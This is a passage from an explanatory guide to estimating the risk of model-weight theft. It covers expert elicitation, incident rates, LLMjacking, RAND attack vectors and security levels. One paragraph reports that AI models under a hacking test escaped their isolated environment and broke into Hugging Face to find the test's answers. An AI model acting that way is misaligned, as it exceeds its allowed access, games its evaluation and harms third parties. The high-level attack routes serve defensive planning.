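Ranges don't supply the missing data, though, and an estimator can easily make them too narrow. They also handle extreme losses poorly. Murray and colleagues expect the damage per attack to have a fat tail, meaning rare catastrophes account for much of the expected loss. They think people struggle to allow for these catastrophes by intuition, and suggest modelling the extremes separately. Ranges also can't simply be multiplied end by end, because the low values are unlikely to all occur together, as are the high values. The usual solution is simulation, which a later section covers.

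### Asking people for estimates

Some of the numbers can come from records of past incidents. Where no useful records exist, experts have to estimate the numbers through a structured procedure called expert elicitation. In the Delphi method, its best-known form, experts estimate separately, see each other's answers and then estimate again. SaferAI uses a variant called the IDEA protocol, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate.

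The procedure begins with a precise question. The example firm might ask, "What is the probability that an outsider using a stolen administrator's password will copy the fine-tuned weights from the cloud host at least once during 2027, if the firm changes none of its controls?" A pilot study by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, shows why the wording matters. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help. The experts wanted to know how well defended the target was, how long the group had and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers had to exclude the responses of two who had misread the question.

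Next, each person writes down a best guess and a 90% range without consulting the others. They should expect a 90% range to contain the true value nine times out of ten. Instead of using a fixed 90% range, participants in the IDEA protocol give the lowest and highest plausible values, then say how confident they are that the truth lies between them. This is meant to reduce systematic errors in confidence. With either method, they also write down their reasons.

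A calibration test gives the assessor some idea of how far to trust these ranges. Each person gives 90% ranges for, say, 20 quantities that the assessor can look up, preferably ones related to security. A well-calibrated person should capture about 18 of the answers, and will capture 16 or more about 96% of the time. Someone who captures only 11 is giving ranges that are far too narrow, and should practise with feedback before returning to the real question. If there is no time for that, the assessor can give the person's estimates less weight.

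Then the group discusses the estimates to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but nobody has to reach a consensus. In the SaferAI pilot, the starting figure for the chance of success at the easiest task without AI was 25%. One expert first estimated 75%, while everybody else answered between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, that expert's estimate was 30%. The researchers kept the groups small because groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion.

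After the discussion, everyone estimates again in private. Keeping the first answers is useful because agreement can come from social pressure as well as from evidence. The pilot had two groups that worked separately from the same materials. For the fourth of the five tasks, the three experts who answered in one group began at 40%, 55% and 60% and finished at 55%, 60% and 60%. The two in the other group began at 32% and 35%, and both finished at 33%. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to 25. If the study had used only one group, the close agreement within it would have looked like a sign that the estimates were accurate.

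The last step is to pool the answers. If three people put the probability of an event at 2%, 5% and 20%, the median is 5% and the mean is 9%. The mean gives more weight to the most worried person, which may be sensible if the event would be ruinous. Averaging the ends of ranges is riskier. If one person says 1 to 3% and another says 20 to 40%, the average is 10.5 to 21.5%, and neither person thinks most of that range is likely. Murray and colleagues avoid this in their larger study by drawing random values from each expert's estimates in equal proportion, so the combined result keeps the experts' differing opinions.

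Training improves people's probability estimates, but only to a limited extent. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that should have missed the true answer only 2% of the time. The ranges missed far more often, and feedback reduced the misses but left them well above 2%. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module of less than an hour in a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and found that it improved accuracy scores by 6 to 11% over untrained forecasters. Neither study concerned attacks on AI models, where people rarely learn whether they were right and so have little chance to improve.

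Experts in a subject aren't necessarily good at judging their own uncertainty. Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts in their larger study gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one would expect if they knew they were outliers. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. The correlation doesn't measure accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong. One expert also gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently having overlooked it.

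### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

SaferAI's larger study is the most detailed published attempt to apply this approach to AI and security. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the general method. The study covers nine kinds of cyberattack that criminals or states could carry out with the help of AI, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and grades attackers on the OC1 to OC5 scale. None of the nine is an attack on an AI model, so the example firm can't take its numbers from them. It can borrow their structure, which extends FAIR's by splitting the number of attempts in two:

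expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The researchers divide the probability of success into steps, each conditional on the one before. In their model of ransomware attacks by OC3 groups on small and medium-sized companies, the baseline probabilities are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving to other machines and 80% for causing the damage. Multiplied together, these give about an 11% chance that an attack succeeds. Small errors in the estimates also compound. If the true figure for every step were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 23%, about twice as much.

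Nine cybersecurity experts, of 43 invited, estimated how these figures would change as AI became able to solve harder tasks from two security benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. They broadly agreed that AI able to solve only the easier tasks would hardly help an attacker get in, while AI that could exploit the more difficult vulnerabilities might raise the chance of getting in to nearly 100%. Their probability estimates were much closer together than their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers. The researchers note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1.

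The experts disagreed most about how attackers would behave. Some expected AI to bring in new ransomware groups, while others thought technical skill was never the main barrier, since a newcomer needs a reputation and connections to other criminals. They also disagreed about whether groups that could automate more attacks would want to, given the greater risk of being caught. One of the largest disagreements in their probability estimates was over getting victims to pay, because many doubted that skill at coding implied skill at negotiation. One argument relevant to a company that serves hospitals was that ransomware that threatened to harm patients could extract much larger payments.

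Experts in the pilot had disagreed in a similar way. They estimated that the models available in early 2025 would raise the chance of creating working malware from 25% to between 30 and 35%. For a model that could solve nearly everything in the benchmark, their estimates ranged from 40 to 65%. Experts with higher estimates thought that a model able to solve such difficult puzzles would greatly help criminals who lacked technical skill. Those with lower estimates thought that real malware development was too messy for isolated puzzles to predict much. More benchmark results of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, and Murray and colleagues recommend studies that directly compare attackers with and without AI. Both studies' estimates for "current" AI also predate the models of 2026.

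Because elicitation takes so much expert time, SaferAI also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the role of five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, the only one the human experts estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's. A company that uses a language model for its estimates should therefore be most suspicious of those for the number of attempts and the size of the loss.

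Oddly, the simulated experts' estimates also made the estimated risk lower with current AI than with none in two of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can reduce a mean even if the best guess stays the same. SaferAI calculates the mean of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. With invented losses of $0, $1 million and $20 million, the mean is $4 million. If someone lowers only the highest value, to $5 million, the mean falls to $1.5 million. The example firm should therefore spend at least as long on the upper end of a loss range as on the best guess.

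Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The firm can still use their work to identify which factors to estimate and which of those people find hardest.

### When ratings are enough

Ratings suffice when a more exact estimate would not change the decision. If the example firm finds a storage folder with its weights open to the public, it should close the folder that afternoon without estimating a probability. Ratings also suffice when a contract or law requires a control regardless of the risk. They work for a first pass through a long list of scenarios too, provided the assessor sets aside only those that are clearly both unlikely and low-impact. Unlikely but high-impact scenarios should stay on the list, because a matrix is most misleading for them.

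Ratings are more useful when everyone knows what they mean. The firm could define "low" as less than once in ten years and "high impact" as a loss of more than $1 million, and write down the estimate behind each rating. This takes a few extra minutes and lets a reviewer see whether a risk is in the middle of a category or at its edge.

The firm needs annual rates and ranges of loss to weigh the price of a control against the losses it would prevent, to add several risks together, or to compare a frequent small loss with a rare large one. It has to do all three with its four scenarios, because its budget will not cover every control for every threat. So it uses these figures for those four and keeps ratings for sorting new scenarios that staff raise during the year.

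## Estimating attack frequency from incident records

The example firm needs an annual rate for each of its four scenarios, and it can make a first estimate from past incidents at similar organizations. Weight theft is the hardest to estimate because so few thefts are public. The assessor chooses a group of organizations, counts the thefts among them and divides by the time over which they could have happened. The assessor then corrects the result for thefts that never became public and for changes in what attackers can do.

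### Choosing a reference class

Statisticians call such a group a reference class. The class of all companies would supply plenty of data, but most companies have no model of their own to steal. The class of companies that draft discharge letters with a 70-billion-parameter model may contain only the example firm. The assessor wants the narrowest class that still has enough members to estimate a frequency, and can test each restriction by asking whether it would matter to the attacker in the scenario. A criminal group looking for a ransom probably doesn't care whether its victim sells software to hospitals or to dentists, so the class can include both kinds of company.

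The unit of time is the organization-year, which is one organization observed for one year. Suppose the assessor finds 200 companies that held their own models trained on health data throughout 2026, which gives 200 organization-years (the figures for this class are invented). Going back to 2023 would give a longer record, but fewer companies had such models then, and attackers had weaker tools.

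If the class is too small, the assessor can start from a more common event. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals break into 2% of health-data companies a year, and that one intruder in ten would copy a model's weights. The annual rate of weight theft is then 0.2%. The first figure could come from records, but the second would need expert judgement.

### When the record shows no thefts

Suppose the assessor finds no theft of weights in the 200 organization-years. An estimate of zero would not be credible, but the assessor can still calculate an upper bound. If thefts happen independently at a steady rate r, the probability of seeing none is e^(−200r). This probability is 5% at a rate of 1.5% a year and lower at higher rates, so the assessor can use 1.5% as a 95% upper bound. When no incidents are found, dividing 3 by the number of organization-years gives approximately this bound.

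An upper bound is not a best guess. To get one, the assessor can use a Bayesian update, which begins with a prior (a statement of which rates seemed plausible before the count) and revises it in light of the count. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone who wants the prior to have little influence. For counts like these, it has the effect of adding half an event:

mean rate = (events + 0.5) ÷ organization-years

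With no thefts, the mean is 0.5 ÷ 200, or 0.25% a year. With one theft it is 0.75%, so a single event triples the estimate. When data are this sparse, the prior also has more influence than is usually assumed. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, adds a whole event instead of half, which doubles the estimate for no thefts to 0.5%. After ten thefts the two priors would give 5.25% and 5.5%, so the choice would hardly matter.

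The assessor can also use expert opinion as the prior. If a panel estimates the rate of theft at 2% a year, and the assessor gives that estimate as much weight as a record of one theft in 50 organization-years, adding the 200 organization-years without a theft lowers the estimate to 1 ÷ 250, or 0.4% a year.

All these formulas assume that thefts happen independently. But one criminal campaign can hit a dozen companies in a week, and those thefts are weaker evidence of how many to expect next year than a dozen unrelated ones would be.

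### Thefts that never become public

A theft enters the public record only if the victim notices and discloses it. If victims notice half of all thefts and disclose two-fifths of those, one theft in five becomes public, and the assessor multiplies the observed rate by five. If the record contains no thefts, multiplying leaves the rate at zero, so the assessor divides the organization-years by five instead. Watching 200 companies for a year with a one-in-five chance of hearing about each theft provides about as much evidence as a complete record of 40 companies for a year.

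| Thefts on record | Mean rate if all become public | Mean rate if one in five does | 95% upper bound if one in five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 0.75% | 3.75% | 11.9% |

The one-in-five figure is invented, and the true fraction is hard to establish because nobody can count unnoticed thefts. With no recorded thefts, the mean rate would be 0.5% if the fraction were one in two and 5% if it were one in twenty. The firm could narrow this range by asking other companies in confidence about thefts they had kept quiet, though this would not uncover thefts they had missed.

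Disclosure also takes time, so any record undercounts attacks in its latest months. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks AI did not publish details of a second October intrusion until November 9.

### What the records contain

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, so they favour incidents that journalists heard about and found interesting. ATLAS is closer to what a security assessor needs, and Cunningham and Dotter count more than 20 new case studies from the latest phase of work on it. *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, explains that ATLAS draws on demonstrations by security teams as well as real attacks, so an assessor can't estimate attack frequency by adding up its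 cases. Case studies also lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate, since nobody records the organizations that had no incidents.

MITRE also runs a private incident-sharing scheme, launched in October 2024. Organizations that submit an incident can join a community that receives protected, anonymized data about other members' incidents, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024). Victims may be more candid under these terms, but outsiders can't count the incidents. The scheme accepts accidents as well as attacks (MITRE 2024 mentions both), so even a member would have to separate the two before calculating an attack rate.

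The best-known breach survey is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the survey, and IBM, which sells security products and services, sponsors and analyses it. More than 20% of the organizations surveyed reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The figure was 13% in the previous edition, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, but the two surveys may not have asked the question in the same way.

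The 20% is a share of breached organizations, not an annual rate for all companies, because IBM states that all 602 organizations in the survey had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. If 5% of all companies suffer a breach in a year (an invented figure), then 20% of those is 1% of all companies. The category also covers much more than weight theft. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins and badly configured cloud services, each at 27%, and a breach of either kind could leave the weights untouched.

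Some records count attempts instead of successes. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*. Most were attempts to find models or exposed configuration files, or to use stolen keys. The count suggests that the example firm should expect strangers to probe any service it exposes to the internet. The count doesn't show how many would get past a password, because Symantec built the decoy to look open.

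### Stolen access and stolen weights in 2026

The 2026 record has much more on stolen access to models than on stolen weights. In LLMjacking, criminals use someone else's keys or passwords to run AI models at that person's expense, or sell the access to others. The thief can use the model but gets no copy of it, so LLMjacking is not weight theft. It still matters to the example firm because a stolen cloud password may also give access to the storage that holds its weights.

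*The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2, 2026), published by Google Threat Intelligence Group with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, describes several such cases, with victims in financial services, retail, technology and transportation. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases and reached a total of $1 million at some organizations. In one case, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

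Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that the same attacker was supplying a resale service that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes the resale service can profit only by using stolen keys. The intruders also turned on AI services that some victims had switched off. The reference class for LLMjacking is therefore any company whose cloud account could run AI models, whether or not it uses them.

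The security company Wiz recorded a surge in incidents that autumn. Its report *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine platforms for building and hosting AI applications that disclosed incidents in October. Infobae reports that the number of platforms had reached at least 14 by early November. In several cases the intruders looked for customers' AI keys. Wiz traced two stolen keys that attackers used for about 2.5 million calls, worth more than $100,000 at list prices. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, Railway, one of the platforms, later put unauthorized use of its customers' keys at $740,000 and promised to cover whatever the AI providers did not refund.

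Wiz found no common flaw behind the 14 incidents and too little evidence to attribute them all to one group. Three of the platforms reported signs of a swarm of AI agents, but unrelated criminals can use the same tools. Many incidents were still under investigation, so the assessor can't tell whether to treat them as 14 independent events or as a few campaigns.

Even with that settled, the count would be hard to turn into an annual rate. Suppose there are 500 such platforms (an invented number). Fourteen incidents in about five weeks is 2.8% of them, or about 28% a year if the pace continued. If no other platform had an incident all year, the annual rate would be 2.8%. People noticed these five weeks because they were unusually bad, so an assessor who extrapolates from them alone will probably overestimate the annual rate.

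Google owns Wiz, so their findings are not independent. According to Shivam (2026), CrowdStrike, a competitor, also describes LLMjacking in its 2026 threat report, including a case with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, reports a growing number of cases. All these companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Railway's estimate is more trustworthy in this respect, since a victim has little reason to exaggerate a loss it has promised to cover.

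There are far fewer records of stolen weights. According to SiliconANGLE, a September 2026 Google report described extortionists who took a healthcare organization's own model and drug research and demanded money not to publish them. This case is close to the example firm's first scenario and shows that such extortion happens, but not how often. The firm should add it to its count only if the victim is one of the 200 companies in its class. The uncorrected estimate would then rise from 0.25% to 0.75%. To count a victim outside the class, the firm would have to widen the class to include all similar organizations, most of which presumably lost nothing.

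The two records may exaggerate how much more common stolen access is than weight theft. A victim of LLMjacking eventually gets a bill, while a company whose weights someone has copied may never find out. The firm should therefore use a larger correction for unreported weight thefts than for unreported stolen access. Stolen access may still be more common, because a thief can sell it within hours and doesn't need the hardware to run a large model.

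### Why past rates go stale

A rate from past records applies to next year only if attackers, targets and defences stay much the same. Attackers are changing as AI models get better at cybersecurity tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models then exceeded both trends.

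These figures are based on little data, since only six tasks took experts eight hours or more. AISI also cautions that they don't show how well the models would do against defended, real-world systems. A later AISI test came closer to measuring that. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

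The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest grade of attacker. But a hobbyist could not simply have repeated the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no security team was watching the network. An error in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, but he advised organizations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

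In July 2026, a real intrusion affected Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which it had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the test's answers.

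An assessor who listed only attackers with a motive to harm Hugging Face would have missed this one. Anyone who blamed criminals when logging the incident on July 16 would have had to correct the entry within a week. The incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so GPT-5.6 Sol's later failures on Zero Energy don't show that it is harmless to real companies.

### Adjusting the rate

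The firm wants a rate for 2027, and its record covers 2026. A simple adjustment assumes that successful attacks grow at some fraction of the speed of AI capability:

adjusted rate = past rate × 2^(s × t ÷ d)

Here t is the 12 months from the middle of the record to the middle of the forecast year, d is the time capability takes to double, and s is the share of capability growth that shows up in successful attacks. At s = 1, thefts double whenever capability does, and at s = 0 they don't change. The table starts from the 1.25% the firm got after correcting for unreported thefts.

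| Share of growth (s) | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 7.3% |

AISI's measurements help estimate d, but they don't determine s, which affects the result more. The cost of the Zero Energy runs is one argument for a high s, since attackers can make more attempts when each one is cheaper. A low s is reasonable if the main limit on theft is something AI doesn't supply, such as a buyer for the stolen model. Defenders use AI too, so s could be negative.

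The formula also assumes smooth growth, which may be wrong for a particular target. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy, but its successors always did, so a defence can hold until a model passes some threshold and then fail almost completely.

Criminals may also have to wait for such models. AISI found in 2026 that openly downloadable models perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A constant delay would not change the adjustment because it would apply equally to the record and the forecast. But the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, and if it narrows by another two or three months, criminals will gain roughly an extra half-doubling. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, the year the firm is forecasting.

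Recent attack counts can be used to check the formula. In late November, McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, reported 20 more incidents related to the October surge and a threefold rise in requests for Wiz's incident-response team. If weight theft had also tripled, the firm's 1.25% would become 3.75%. However, the requests cover many kinds of intrusion, and some may come from companies that publicity has made more nervous.

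The firm estimates the likelihood of its weight-theft scenario at 0.5% to 10% a year, with 2% as its best guess. For the low end, it assumes that half of all thefts become public and that attacks don't increase. For the high end, it allows for more hidden thefts or faster growth in attacks, but not the worst case of both together. These figures are for a typical company in the class, and the firm may be better or worse protected.

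## Weight theft and exposure

The example firm first used incident records to estimate a 2% chance each year that its weights would be stolen, but that figure is for a typical company with a model trained on health data. The firm can make a second estimate from its own systems by working out the steps a thief would take to reach the weights file and how likely each step is to succeed. This also shows which step a new control would make harder.

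### Routes to the weight file

The simplest way to steal a model's weights is to log in as someone who is allowed to read the file. Programs usually log in with a token, a string of characters that works like a password, and developers sometimes leave tokens in code they publish. In late 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched Hugging Face for exposed tokens and found at least 1,500 that still worked, which gave access to more than 700 business accounts. One researcher reported taking more than 10,000 private models, according to TechRadar's *Millions of Meta LLama AI platform users could be at risk*.

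Attackers can also steal weights through flaws in the serving software, which loads the weights and answers requests. This software needs the weights in readable form, so an intruder who can run code on a serving machine can usually read them even if the firm encrypts the stored file. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* describes two such flaws, from 2023 and 2024. Attackers used one in Ray, a framework for running AI workloads, to break into those workloads. The other, in llama-cpp-python, a package for running language models, affected more than 6,000 models that depended on it.

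A thief can also steal weights through a supplier, such as a cloud host. Cloud hosts often run several customers' programs on the same machines and separate them with software partitions called containers. Wiz's researchers spent a year testing three hosts: Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They uploaded models that contained malicious code, broke out of their containers and reached other customers' files. By their own account in TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), they could access millions of confidential models, datasets and pieces of code. Before the hosts fixed the flaws Wiz reported, a thief could have stolen a customer's weights even if the customer had excellent passwords.

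An engineer who fine-tunes a model needs access to its weights, so restricting access to authorized staff doesn't stop this kind of insider from taking them. Physical access is the remaining route, and it can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into. The example firm rents its servers, so it relies on its host to guard the building, but it must protect its own laptops.

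A mistake, such as an open storage folder, can also expose the weights with no attacker involved.

### RAND's estimates for each attacker

RAND's 2024 study divides these routes into 38 attack vectors, or methods of attack, in nine categories: running unauthorized code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI, difficult access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply chain attacks and human intelligence. Two of the vectors, model extraction and distillation, belong to a separate threat.

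RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that never became public. It interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six were national security officials, and the rest came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats.

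The experts estimated how likely a single operation at each attacker grade would be to succeed with each attack vector. RAND showed them its draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. RAND discarded opinions that the evidence contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

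A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, 2 means 20 to 40%, 3 means 40 to 60%, 4 means 60 to 80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The table lists nine of the vectors, grouped by route.

| Route | Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Social engineering (tricking people into giving access) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Credentials | Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
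| Software | Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Software | Finding and exploiting a flaw unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers | Services and equipment the organization uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Insiders | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
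| Mistakes | Incorrect configuration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The criminal group in the example firm's scenario belongs at OC3. At that grade, only two of the 38 vectors score 5: social engineering and expanding access that the intruder already has. Together they fit the scenario fairly well, since a criminal might trick an employee into giving up a password and then gain administrator rights. Configuration mistakes never score above 3, even for the most capable states, probably because the score includes the chance that the target has the weakness at all, which doesn't depend on the attacker's skill.

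Nine vectors, including armed break-ins, score 1 for every attacker grade up to OC3, but score higher for state attackers. (RAND counts eight in its text but lists nine in its table.) The firm can leave these vectors out of its main estimate because it expects few state attackers.

All the scores are expert judgements, and some deserve more trust than others. The experts broadly agreed about ordinary cyberattacks and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and states. On attacks specific to AI, most agreed only that the uncertainty was large. The example firm's scenario depends mostly on scores that the experts agreed about, but an assessment of a military laboratory would depend on the contested ones.

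The scores are also conditional on somebody attempting the attack. They don't measure how often that will happen, so an assessor can't derive an annual rate from them. A company that nobody targets would get the same scores as one that gangs probe every week.

RAND scored feasibility as of 2024. It marked seven vectors whose feasibility could change very quickly, including social engineering and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark the discovery of unknown software flaws, which it scored at 1 for amateurs. The low cost of the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy runs has since put that score in doubt, although those runs attacked a simulated network that nobody was defending.

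### What the five security levels require

RAND used these scores to help decide which protections belong at each security level. A measure against an attack vector goes into the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector. Bribery, for example, scores 1 at OC2 and 4 at OC3, and an insider-threat programme first appears at SL3. RAND also adjusted the levels after further rounds of expert comment. SL2, SL3 and SL4 each include all the measures from the levels below.

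| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Access controls and logs for sensitive files, multifactor login, encryption where practical, fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys for sensitive access, monitoring of copies across the network, external security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3 | Access to weights only through software that makes copying harder, approval by more than one person, automatic detection of unusual activity, two independent layers of security |
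| SL4 | OC4 | Isolated storage for weights, limits on output speed enforced by hardware, no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | OC5 | Protection that can withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND describes SL1 as insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers. SL2 consists mostly of good standard practice applied everywhere. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, a company has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. RAND offers the measures as a starting point for security teams rather than a compliance standard. A company could adopt every measure on a list and still set one up incorrectly.

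It is uncertain how many developers have reached these levels. In their 2026 study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss a separate scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how used to build models. They write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures needed at the lower levels of that scale. This is weak evidence about the original levels, which they call WSL1 to WSL5 (weight security levels). The claim is tentative, and they point out that a company may reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights. Even if the claim also holds for weights, measures at SL2 should stop an opportunist but not an organized criminal group.

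They also find that reaching the top two levels for insights would change how an organization works and might require government help. They expect the conflict with productivity to be worse for insights than for weights, because a company can keep weights in one place, while insights are spread among people, conversations and documents. An employee can also reveal an insight in conversation, which isn't possible with 140 GB of weights. The experts in the 2026 study rated human intelligence threats to insights as highly feasible for every attacker, even amateurs, whereas bribery scores 1 for amateurs in the weights table.

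The example firm can't assume it is as well protected as a frontier developer, so it checks its own systems against the lists. It has everything in SL1 but finds two gaps in SL2 (both invented for this example). Its administrators log in with a password and a code sent by text message instead of a hardware key, and nobody monitors copies of the weights.

### Multiplying the steps

To turn a route into an annual rate, the assessor divides it into steps and multiplies their frequencies:

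annual rate of theft = serious intrusions per year × share that reach the weights × share of those that copy them before containment

The firm defines a serious intrusion as one in which an outsider takes control of an account or machine inside its cloud systems. From its own logs and reports from similar companies, it expects 0.4 of these a year, or two every five years. It estimates that one in four would reach the weights, and that one in five of those would end with the intruder holding a copy. With these invented figures, the rate is

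0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year

or one theft every 50 years on average. The first two numbers alone give 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the firm should expect an intruder to be able to read its weights about once in ten years. It needs this rate of exposure as well, because after each exposure it would have to investigate and might never establish whether anybody took a copy.

Each of the three estimates could plausibly be half or double the true value. If all three were wrong by that much in the same direction, which is unlikely, the rate would be as low as 0.0025 or as high as 0.16. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the combined uncertainty would be a factor of about 3.3 (2 raised to the power √3) either way, or a range of 0.006 to 0.066. The firm expects some of its errors to be correlated, because if its logs are worse than it believes, it would underestimate both how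 often intruders reach the weights and how often they leave with a copy. It therefore uses a factor of four, which gives a plausible range of 0.005 to 0.08.

This best guess matches the one from incident records, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who chose the step estimates already knew the earlier answer was 2% and may have unintentionally adjusted their figures towards it. A company can reduce this problem by having someone who hasn't seen the first estimate make the second. The firm adopts 0.02 with the range of 0.005 to 0.08, because the steps describe its own systems rather than those of a typical company.

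Other routes need different steps. Insider theft, for example, doesn't require an intrusion, so the estimate starts with the number of people who have access. If 12 employees can read the weights, each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of trying to take them, and half of those attempts succeed, the annual rate is 12 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.006. These figures are also invented. A real company would do a similar calculation for each route and add the rates. The example firm uses only its one theft scenario in later calculations.

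### Why the steps are not independent

Each share has to apply to the intruders who have completed the previous step, and they aren't typical of all intruders. Suppose one in four of the firm's intruders starts with an administrator's password, while the others start with an ordinary employee's account and have to gain access to an administrator's.

| Starting point | Share of intrusions | Reach the weights | Copy them, having reached them |
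|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator's password | 25% | 70% | 26% |
| Ordinary account | 75% | 10% | 6% |

Overall, 25% of intruders reach the weights, as in the firm's calculation. Most of those who do had an administrator's password, so the average chance of copying the weights among them is 20%. Averaging the two chances of copying over all intruders would instead give 11% and an annual rate of 0.011, just over half the correct figure.

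Splitting the intrusions like this also helps the firm choose a control. About 91% of the expected thefts start with an administrator's password, although only a quarter of the intrusions do. So hardware keys for a few administrators would probably prevent more thefts than another training course for the whole staff.

Multiplying the scores in RAND's table to estimate the likelihood of a multi-step attack gives a result that is too low. RAND's score for each vector already includes the attacker's ability to carry out other attacks that have to come first, so multiplying the scores counts that difficulty twice. For a criminal group, for example, social engineering and expanding access both score 5, and finding a less secure copy of the data scores 3. The midpoints of those bands are 90%, 90% and 50%, so multiplying them would give about 41%.

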